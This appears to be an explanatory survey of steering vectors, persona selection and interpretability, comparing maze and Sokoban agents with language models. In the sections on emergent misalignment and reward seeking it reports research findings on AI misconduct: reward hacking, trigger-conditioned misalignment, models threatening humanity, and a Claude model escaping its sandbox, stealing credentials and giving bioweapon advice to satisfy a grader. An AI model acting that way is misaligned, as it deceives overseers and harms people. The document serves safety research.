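Later experiments used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on larger models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion:

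| | OPT, normal | OPT, steered | Llama 3, normal | Llama 3, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of completions | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative film reviews that the model continued positively | 44.5% | 56.4% | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Positive film reviews that the model continued negatively | 17.5% | 43.2% | 13.8% | 26.8% |

Steering changed sentiment substantially, but it also made the reviews score 1.5 to 3 times worse on a measure of fluency. The reduction in toxicity was small, especially for Llama 3.

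The striking completions also look better than typical ones because the researchers tried different pairs of prompts and published the most convincing of three results for each example. Some vectors failed. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced completions as hostile as before. When the researchers repeated five of their examples on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the vectors for love and praise worked, but those for anger, avoiding talk of injuries and moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome did not.

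### What had to change

Any two mazes produce activations of the same shape, so subtracting one set from another is easy. Prompts vary in length, so Activation Addition has to pad them and align their tokens. The researchers also had to decide where in the text to add the vector, and they always started at the first token, although adding it later had a stronger effect. Changing the last position reliably broke the syntax.

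The best layer also depended on the vector. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the love vector worked best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. The team edited the maze agent about halfway through its network.

Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced in December 2023, changes more of the procedure. They criticise Activation Addition for working inconsistently across behaviours and prompts, and they replace its single pair with hundreds. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with its two possible answers. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the answers are "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The two texts differ only in the final letter, so their tokens line up automatically.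 The steering vector is the average difference in activations at that letter:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\, c_p,\, c_n) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the question, $c_p$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $c_n$ is the other answer, and $a_L$ gives the activations at layer $L$.

Averaging is necessary because the activation difference from a single pair also includes the difference between the letters A and B. Suppose the behaviour contributes $b$ to the difference and the letters contribute $\ell$. If A is the matching answer in half the questions and B in the other half, half the differences are $b + \ell$ and half are $b - \ell$, so their average is $b$.

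| | Maze vectors | Activation Addition | Contrastive Activation Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A maze with and without one change | Two short prompts | Many questions, each with both answers |
| Where researchers read the activations | The whole layer, with the agent at the start | All tokens of both prompts | The answer letter |
| Where they add the vector | The whole layer, at every move | From the first token of the prompt | Every token after the user's prompt |
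| Choice of layer | About halfway | Different for different vectors | The layer with the largest effect in a test of all layers |

Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The earlier success was with GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, so it hadn't shown that steering works on language models trained with reinforcement learning. They then computed vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B and added them to the chat version. The vectors still had a large effect, particularly between layers 10 and 15. Most of the directions they used must therefore have existed before the model's chat training, including its reinforcement learning, whereas a maze agent's vectors can't predate its reinforcement learning.

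### Who borrowed from whom?

The link from the maze work to GPT-2 XL is unusually well documented. Turner, Ulisse Mini and Monte MacDiarmid worked on both projects, Turner wrote down his conjecture about language models during the maze project, and the Activation Addition paper cites the maze work. The Contrastive Activation Addition paper, which Turner co-wrote, doesn't cite the maze work but names Activation Addition as a similar earlier technique.

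But the maze team had also borrowed from research on language models. Mini and colleagues credit the idea of a contrast pair to Burns and colleagues, who in 2022 used pairs of opposite statements to look for a representation of truth in language models. They also take the term "steering vector" from a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, who had steered a language model by adding vectors to its activations. Subramani and colleagues found each vector by optimisation, while the maze team subtracted the activations in one run from those in another.

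Other researchers were working on similar ideas. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who had earlier changed Othello-GPT's moves by editing its activations, developed Inference-Time Intervention in 2023. This method uses probes to find attention heads that respond differently to true and false statements, then shifts those heads' activations towards truth. Turner and colleagues say it was developed independently. They also report that Zou and colleagues' "representation engineering", a broader set of methods for reading and steering language models, came after their own work, but this order doesn't show where Zou and colleagues got the idea.

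| Date | Work | Kind of network |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Subramani and colleagues find steering vectors by optimisation | Language model |
| 2022 | Burns and colleagues use contrast pairs to look for truth | Language model |
| By January 2023 | The maze team finds the cheese vector | Game-playing agent |
| Mid-2023 | Inference-Time Intervention | Language model |
| August 2023 | Activation Addition paper | Language model |
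| October 2023 | Maze paper | Game-playing agent |
| December 2023 | Contrastive Activation Addition | Language model trained with human feedback |

The maze results seem to have convinced one group that simple subtraction was worth trying on language models, which counts as a transfer. But something similar would very probably have reached language models within the year without the maze work, because Li and colleagues developed a similar method by a different route. The maze paper also presents the transfer as going from language models to agents. It cites three studies that steered language models and describes its own contribution as showing that such techniques can also steer an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

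### How reliably does it work?

Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that tells the model how to behave. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behaviour, on 50 questions that they had not used to compute the vectors:

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
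| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes by its developers) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Steering alone did better than the prompt for four of the seven behaviours, and using both usually did best. The most important exception was sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where adding the vector made the model slightly less sycophantic. The paper nonetheless reports that steering worked consistently for all seven behaviours. These results are averages, so they don't show how often steering had the opposite of its intended effect on individual questions.

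The researchers acknowledge that they did not search thoroughly for good prompts, so the comparison may favor steering. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and newer models generally follow instructions better. The results therefore don't show that steering would do better than a good prompt today.

Steering had less consistent effects when the model wrote freely than when it answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. GPT-4 rated the free-form answers of Llama 2 7B Chat for each behaviour on a scale up to 10. Steering raised the score for preferring immediate rewards from 1.65 to 4.38, but the score for refusal stayed at 4.62. For coordinating with other AIs, adding the vector raised the score from 0.26 to 0.94, and subtracting it also raised the score, to 0.58.

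Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of questions had a larger effect than steering for five of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility, fine-tuning gave a score of 6.49 and steering 4.70. Steering worked better for sycophancy in free text, raising the score from 0.58 to 1.26. Fine-tuning lowered it to zero, although the fine-tuned model had learned to choose the letter of the sycophantic answer. Computing a steering vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

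The researchers checked for side effects using two-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They conclude that steering did not significantly affect performance, and most scores stayed near the normal 0.63. But subtracting the hallucination vector reduced the score to 0.57. Guessing would score 0.50, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Larger multipliers also made the model's text worse, which limits how strongly researchers can steer a behaviour.

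Steering has since also worked on reasoning models, as in Ward and colleagues' backtracking experiment. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside Claude models, which is a more precise edit than adding an average difference. They knew exactly which concept to replace and what the new answer should be.

Steering a broad trait to get an unknown result seems much harder. In Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing test, the investigator succeeded less often with a tool for steering models towards honesty than when it could only chat with them. The investigator may have used the tool badly, so this doesn't prove that the steering vector failed to make the models more honest. But the tool didn't help with auditing, which is what many safety researchers would want it for.

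### Changing what a model writes about, or what it pursues

Steering meets the standard for the transfer of a method. The same procedure changes behaviour in both kinds of network, on new inputs and more specifically than a random vector does, though it is unreliable for some behaviours. The maze team also claimed that the agent has several internal representations of its goal of reaching the cheese, and that researchers can redirect the agent by editing a few of them. Steering a language model successfully doesn't show that this finding transfers too.

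A steering vector need not correspond to a few places in the network. The cheese vector changes a whole layer, and separate edits to channels showed how much one activation can do. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token, and Turner and colleagues added the "weddings" vector to only some of them. The text became more about weddings fairly smoothly as they included more numbers, and they found nothing like channel 55. Although the "weddings" vector is a single direction, its effect seems to depend on numbers throughout the residual stream.

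A narrower range of layers may matter. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and added them at other layers. The vectors worked at several earlier layers, sometimes better than at layer 13, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then. This result shows how late an edit can still make a difference, but not where the model represents a goal.

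It is also unclear whether these experiments changed any goals. Turner and colleagues speculate that Activation Addition changes the mix of active goals in a model, but GPT-2 XL can write about weddings without pursuing any goal. Even the survival-instinct vector only made Llama 2 more likely to choose certain answers to questions about survival. The model had no opportunity to protect itself, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would.

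The maze agent, by contrast, has to make a series of correct moves to reach the corner. In an equivalent experiment, researchers would give a language model a multi-step task with two possible targets and compute a vector from runs in which the prompt assigned one target or the other. They would then add the vector while the prompt still named the original target. If the model went to the other target in new layouts and still described both targets' positions correctly, that would be evidence of an editable goal.

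The closest existing result is discouraging. Arghal and colleagues patched GPT-OSS-20B one layer at a time, and this never changed its move. An averaged vector might work better because it would isolate the target from the other differences between two grids, but they didn't test one.

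## Does a game-playing agent have anything like a persona?

Researchers have steered language models towards sycophancy, a survival instinct and other traits that people normally attribute to a character. One explanation for these traits is that the models learn from text to imitate many characters, and later training makes them play one character most of the time. If this explanation is right, rewarding a behaviour may affect a maze agent quite differently from a language model, because the maze agent was not trained on text.

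### One character out of many

Predicting the next line of a novel or a forum argument is easier with some model of the speaker. A base model therefore learns to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training refines one of these, the helpful Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits largely determine how a chatbot behaves.

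They don't claim the idea is new. Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus both published versions of it in 2022. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction for general readers, recommends janus's essay "Simulators" and a later essay, "the void", by nostalgebraist.

In its strictest form, the idea treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. If a model learns to give response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability of each character $c$ changes according to Bayes' rule:

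$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)$$

Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% chance that the Assistant is honest and a 1% chance that it is a saboteur. Without being asked, an honest assistant writes insecure code 0.1% of the time, and a saboteur does so half the time. One example of unrequested insecure code raises the probability of the saboteur to about 83%. If the prompt had asked for insecure code and both characters would have complied, that probability would have stayed at 1%. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is too strong, but it shows why the same response could teach a model different things in different contexts.

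Some of the evidence in Anthropic's *The persona selection model* is behavioural. A Claude model running a small shop told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". It is hard to see why any reward would have encouraged this claim, but a human character in a story might well make it.

Other observations fit less well. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin toss. The toss would decide whether Claude was given a question about dice, which it prefers, or the task of poisoning a city's water, which it strongly disprefers. Claude continued the message 88% of the time with the result leading to the dice question and 1% of the time with the other result. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences were therefore affecting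 the user's message, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

On one view, this happens because the network has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. On the opposite view, the network only simulates characters, and the Assistant's traits have leaked into the others. An intermediate possibility is that training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, a model might be able to write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, which would deceive users even though neither character lies.

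Marks and colleagues apply their account to game-playing networks. Networks trained from random weights to play chess and Go had no characters to draw on, so any agency they have cannot come from a persona.

### Looking for characters in the activations

If a model plays characters, its activations should differ from one character to another. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with persona vectors. Their method takes a plain-language description of a trait, such as "evil", and automatically generates responses that show the trait and responses that don't. As in ordinary steering, the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that subtracting this vector can suppress traits a model picked up in fine-tuning.

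Chen and colleagues also found that system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all shifted the model's activations along the same vectors. Marks and colleagues take this to mean that training can select a persona much as a prompt does. The "evil" vector breaks down into sparse autoencoder features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which all activate on pretraining text about those subjects.

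Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked at whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions per role, giving 1,200 answers. Another language model judged how fully each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that passed. They did the same for the model answering as itself, then subtracted the average of the role vectors $\bar{h}_r$ from the default one:

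$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

The direction called the Assistant Axis roughly matches the main direction along which the roles vary, which has consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The roles fell in a very similar order along that main direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a character. Steering the models towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. Often they still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice.

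A constant push can also distort ordinary conversations, so the researchers developed activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

With $v$ scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activations lie towards the Assistant, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the edit raises a value of 3 to 5 and leaves a value of 6 unchanged. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and $\tau$ using these same tests, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit.

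The axis measures how much the model resembles its usual Assistant, not how morally good the character is. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also took the axis from two tuned models and used it to steer the base versions of those models. When the base models continued "My job is to", steering made them more likely to describe a therapist or consultant and less likely to mention a religious purpose. At least part of what the axis represents therefore existed before post-training. The experiment can't show what reinforcement learning added, because the tuned models had also gone through supervised training.

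### When reward changes more than the rewarded behaviour

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it express malice in unrelated conversations, a result they named emergent misalignment. If the model adopts the character of someone who would write such code, it may adopt that character's other traits too.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment. They rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or for wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. In many of these cases, the model also became misaligned on unrelated questions. Its chains of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". The model received only a numerical reward, whereas supervised training would have given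 it whole bad answers to copy. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data. But safety training made little difference in supervised training on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it writes itself.

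To look for a mechanism behind the misalignment, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then compared GPT-4o before and after supervised training on bad answers, using 44 test prompts, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They steered with each of these features to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad answers.

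The feature's activation also rose substantially when 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared only when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. Training on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

These results support persona selection, but a dictionary built from pretraining text is better at finding features the model learned in pretraining than features it learned later. Most of the feature analysis also concerns GPT-4o after supervised training, so it doesn't show that the same feature caused o3-mini's behaviour after reinforcement learning.

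Later work deals with some of these problems. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting a set of persona directions before any harmful training and comparing them with random directions. Extracting the directions before training gives better evidence that the representation existed before the misalignment than finding a direction in an already misaligned model.

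*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explores a different explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes combining harmful training with a second objective that preserves how the model answers questionnaires in different roles. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters remained distinct, that would show that selection can happen without this collapse.

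The most important practical case is reward hacking, in which a model gets reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking in production environments could also lead to emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates this effect with a simple open-source environment and four or five training runs for most comparisons. Misalignment rose when the model learned to cheat. It rose less when the researchers fixed the flaws in the environment, or left them in and used inoculation prompting, which presents the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt. The effect of the reward therefore depended on how the prompt framed the behaviour, as in the example of the saboteur.

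*Shallow Beliefs* also reports a result that is harder to explain by persona selection. The researchers tried to get the same protection by training the model on invented documents. Tests of its behaviour suggested it had learned the intended belief, but misalignment spread anyway. Documents that taught a new association, rather than one meant to override an old one, did change what the model learned from reward. If training simply updated a model's beliefs about the Assistant, we might expect the documents to work in both cases. Perhaps the model learned to repeat the belief without using it to interpret its own cheating.

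The correlation between cheese and corner in the maze agent's training mazes is enough to explain its goal misgeneralization, without assuming it has a persona. GPT-4o made threats against humanity after training on insecure code, although the code examples contained no such threats. The connection between insecure code and threats apparently came from pretraining, which the maze agent never had.

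### Players on request

A network trained on games can still learn several styles of play. A Decision Transformer learns to predict a player's next action from the situation and a number called the return-to-go, which is the total reward the player will get from that point on. After training, the user can request the moves of a successful player by setting a high return-to-go, or those of an unsuccessful player by setting a low one.

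One researcher examined the internals of a one-layer Decision Transformer with two attention heads, trained on games played by a reinforcement learning agent that was still improving. The player has to reach a green square without hitting a wall or a moving obstacle, and a collision subtracts one point. When given a target return (return-to-go) of 0.90, the model avoided obstacles and went to the goal. At 0, it avoided both the obstacles and the goal, and at −1, it hit obstacles and stayed away from the goal.

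When the researcher then removed one attention head, the model entered the goal from above even when the requested return was −1. Without the other head, it hit obstacles when the requested return was 0.90. The model seems mainly to combine the requested return with what is directly in front of the player, though the researcher presents these results as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence.

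This resembles a persona in that one network can produce several kinds of player, depending on the input. But the "player" may be little more than a few rules that depend on a number. The model's input included the current position but no earlier moves, so it couldn't use them to infer what kind of player it was imitating. The input also determined the player, whereas post-training changes a language model's weights to favour one character.

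In a game, learning can spread from one object to another without a persona. An earlier version of the model learned to avoid obstacles but also tended to avoid the goal. Its input represented an obstacle as 6 and the goal as 8, so the network treated an obstacle as three quarters of a goal. The similarity between the numbers explains why avoidance spread, without assuming that the agent had a cautious or self-defeating character.

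Baldwin's Othello model comes closer to having a persona in one respect, because it has to infer from the game so far which of four player types is playing. Each type has a preferred corner. In the five million training games, each player chose the move nearest that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. The model's predictions favoured the player's preferred corner within the first three moves. The model also made legal moves 98.6% of the time in games where the players had no preferred corner, so it had learned more than the four habits.

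Baldwin's steering never fully reversed a player's preference. His best edit, which added the direction at several layers, made a square near a different corner the most likely move, but the old corner still ranked above the other legal moves. The edit also disrupted the model's representation of the board, which recovered over the following layers. By contrast, the persona features in GPT-4o changed behaviour across many subjects while the text stayed mostly coherent.

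Each type of Othello player also has only one habit, whereas a villain in a story is cruel, lies and breaks the law, which is why rewarding one of these behaviours can encourage the others. To build a real parallel, researchers could give each type of player two unrelated habits, such as preferring a corner and avoiding the edges in the opening. They could train a model on these games, then use reinforcement learning to reward only the corner preference, on late positions where the opening habit never comes up. If the model then also avoided the edges in its openings, it would have learned something like a persona.

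Both models learned by imitating players, so they are consistent with the claim that agents trained only by reward lack this layer. They suggest that the layer depends on having a variety of players to imitate, rather than on language. An agent trained only by reward might still represent other players' styles if it had to cooperate or compete with many of them.

### Does more reinforcement learning weaken the explanation?

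Marks and colleagues expect persona selection to explain less if models learn more new things from larger amounts of reinforcement learning. A comment on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* makes the same argument by citing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which training for agency has a significant effect as it overtakes pretraining in compute. Some newly released models may already be near the point where agency training uses more compute than pretraining.

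There are also reasons to expect personas to persist. A model can easily get reward for almost anything people do in conversation by reusing a character it can already play. Newer pretraining text also describes earlier chatbots, giving later models more examples of AI assistants to imitate. Marks and colleagues say that their account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This was an impression from experience rather than a measurement, and they published it before the most relevant experiment.

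In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model with reinforcement learning in 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no harmful action that would earn a high reward, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

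OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about the grader without special prompting. Such a model looks more like an agent with a goal that becomes active in certain situations, as the maze agent's pursuit of cheese does, than like a villain.

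*RL creates split personas*, an essay without new experiments, tries to reconcile these findings with persona selection. It argues that a model trained with enough reinforcement learning adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. The model could therefore be a good assistant in conversation but cheat on a coding test. The author is confident that this framing makes sense but says it is far from proven.

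Such splits don't require large amounts of reinforcement learning. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model generally behaved well but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the subject had nothing to do with food. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment behind triggers of this kind. This makes the success of inoculation prompting less certain, because a model that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave in contexts that resemble its training.

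Split personas are a plausible explanation, but they make the theory harder to refute, because any behaviour that depends on context could count as a new persona. If the cheating persona is more than a label, it should have traits that the training didn't reward, drawn from how cheaters in text tend to behave. Qi and colleagues' model seems to have few such traits, which favours a learned drive for reward over a character familiar from text.

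Researchers could get better evidence by testing the model's internals. They could take persona directions from the model before it began cheating, then measure how much of the change in its activations those directions explain when a grader is present. They could also suppress the same directions during a simulated attack. If the attack continued while the model's other abilities stayed intact, its pursuit of reward would depend on something the persona directions don't capture, and researchers would have to look for it as they looked for the cheese.

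## Do the methods survive the change of scale?

Researchers can look for a direction that represents one suspected thing, such as a persona or a drive for reward, in a network of any size. Describing everything a network represents is far more work, and the Sokoban agent is one of the few trained agents for which anyone has come close to doing it. Language models are thousands of times larger. Their size is one of several things that make them harder to interpret, though some other differences may make them easier.

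### Ninety-six channels by hand

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban agent, 32 in each layer, and recorded what each responded to. They labelled 59 as "path channels", which hold future moves, 8 as channels for the next move, and 8 as channels for objects such as targets. They found no clear pattern in the other 21.

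The labels are less clear-cut than this count suggests. According to the researchers' notes, one channel marks squares from which a box will move down, but sometimes also squares from which the agent will move right. The researchers grouped another channel with the path channels even though its description starts with "unclear" and suggests that one of its squares may track time.

To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 facts, 5 about the current board and 12 about coming moves. For channels about box moves, the correlation averaged 66% using all 17 facts and 21% using the current board alone, so these channels seem to be about the future. For the unlabelled channels, the figures were 40% and 16%, so some of them may hold part of the plan in a form nobody recognised. However, the agent doesn't depend on them much. Erasing what all 37 non-path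 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 10.5%, compared with 57.6% for the path channels.

Suppose labelling a channel takes half an hour. Labelling all the channels in the Sokoban agent would then take 48 hours, a little over a working week. A language model with 48 layers and a dictionary of 32,768 features for each layer has about 1.6 million features. At the same pace, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 393 years to label them. If the same fraction could not be explained as in the Sokoban agent, some 344,000 features would have no label. Labelling the 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku would take 7,500 years.

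The number of possible connections grows even faster than the number of channels or features. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights between channels to explain how the agent extends its plans. Two layers of 32 channels have 1,024 possible connections between them, while two layers of 32,768 features have about a billion.

The Sokoban researchers automated some of the labelling to check four more agents they had trained from different random weights. Their program gave a channel a label if its activations predicted a particular kind of move with an AUC above 0.95. On the agent they had labelled by hand, the program found seven of the eight next-move channels, and its F1 score for the box and agent channels was 73.7%. But it could only detect kinds of channel that people had already described, and nobody has a list of those kinds for a language model.

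### More features than dimensions

Labeling each neuron in a language model wouldn't work even with unlimited time, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) notes that researchers have proved that superposition happens in toy models and conjecture that it happens in many large ones.

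Let feature $i$ have strength $z_i$ and a direction $d_i$ of length one. The activations are the sum of the active features, and a later layer can estimate feature $j$ by measuring how far they point along $d_j$:

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad d_j \cdot h = z_j + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The last term is interference from the other features. A network with two neurons can fit five features by spacing their directions 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the estimates are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A cut-off of 0.5 picks out the right one. But if the first and third features are both active with strength 1, each gets an estimate of 0.19 and the second gets 0.62, so the same cut-off misses both active features and detects an inactive one.

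Superposition works best when features are rarely active at the same time. This is usually true of text, because most concepts are irrelevant to any given passage. On a Sokoban board, the walls, targets, agent and four boxes are all present at once, so features stored in superposition would constantly interfere with each other.

The Sokoban agent also has less need to save space. It only has to represent a few kinds of object and four directions of movement, and because each channel is a grid, it doesn't need a separate feature for each square. It even has six channels for boxes moving down. Taufeeque and colleagues think the duplicates help plans spread across the board faster and keep near and distant moves separate.

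Architecture also affects how readable a network is. In the agent's recurrent layers, nonlinear functions act on each channel separately, which makes a single channel more likely to mean something. The part of the agent that first processes the image has no such functions, and its individual weights were not readable. The researchers had to multiply the weights of successive layers together to see what the network detected. A transformer's residual stream is more like this first part, because layers read it through matrices that can mix its numbers in any way. Even a small transformer could have unreadable neurons for this reason.

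The number of neurons an agent needs seems to depend on the game. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. Of the 64 neurons in the next layer, the agents used as few as 1 to 3 for a predictable version of Pong, 19 to 26 for Breakout and about 42 for Space Invaders. Removing the active neurons reduced play to a random level. When the convolutional layers were also trained, 55 to 64 neurons became active, so an ordinary agent doesn't leave most of its neurons idle. Their activity may still fill few dimensions, since a later layer in such agents had 51 active neurons but a participation ratio (an estimate of how many dimensions the activity effectively fills) of about 3.6.

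### Letting a dictionary find the features

Since 2023, researchers have mostly dealt with superposition by training sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes how to score the resulting features automatically. Typically, a second language model writes a short description of a feature based on passages where the feature is active, then uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher score.

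This makes it practical to produce millions of labels, but the labels describe the dictionary, which only approximates the network. Du and colleagues' dictionary failed to capture about half the variance in the activations, and even perfect labels for every feature would not have described that half.

Barez and colleagues list further problems, including dead features (which never activate), duplicates, and instability, where a second dictionary trained from different random starting values contains different features. They also list absorption, in which a feature for animals, for example, might stay inactive on the word "rabbit" because a more specific feature already covers it. An auditor who used the animal feature to search for animals would miss mentions of rabbits. The Sokoban channels are also ambiguous, but they are parts of the network itself, so two researchers who disagree about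 a channel's label are still studying the same object.

A more basic doubt is whether a network's activations consist of separate features at all. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that researchers may rely too heavily on the assumption that they do.

A feature with a convincing label may still be of little use. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features and summaries by a language model to generate hypotheses about how language models changed while learning the strategy game Diplomacy. Only some of the hypotheses from the autoencoder helped to predict anything. In a further check, the researchers raised an untrained agent's score by 14.2% by adding to its system prompt, so some of their findings seem to have been useful.

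### Does varied training make features easier to read?

An experiment with the game CoinRun suggests that language models are not worse subjects for interpretability than game-playing agents in every way, even though they are larger and have more superposition. In 2020, researchers trained a small convolutional network on the game and looked for groups of channels that influenced its estimate of success. They found groups for coins, buzzsaws and enemies, mostly in the third of five convolutional layers, and each group consisted of little more than one channel.

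To test a label, the researchers edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw signal. The share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, as the maze agent had other ways to track cheese.

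All of this depended on training the agent on many different levels. When the team used only 100 levels, most of the features became hard to interpret and focused on irrelevant background objects. They proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, only if its training varies enough at that level, and enough variety usually produces them.

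They then trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels, and two researchers independently judged eight features per network. The table gives averages calculated from their results:

| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
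| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The trend is large, but the judgements were subjective. Two researchers gave the same network, trained on 100 levels, scores of 52.5% and 8.75%. They could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also can't separate the effect of diversity from that of skill, because the networks trained on more levels were also better at new ones.

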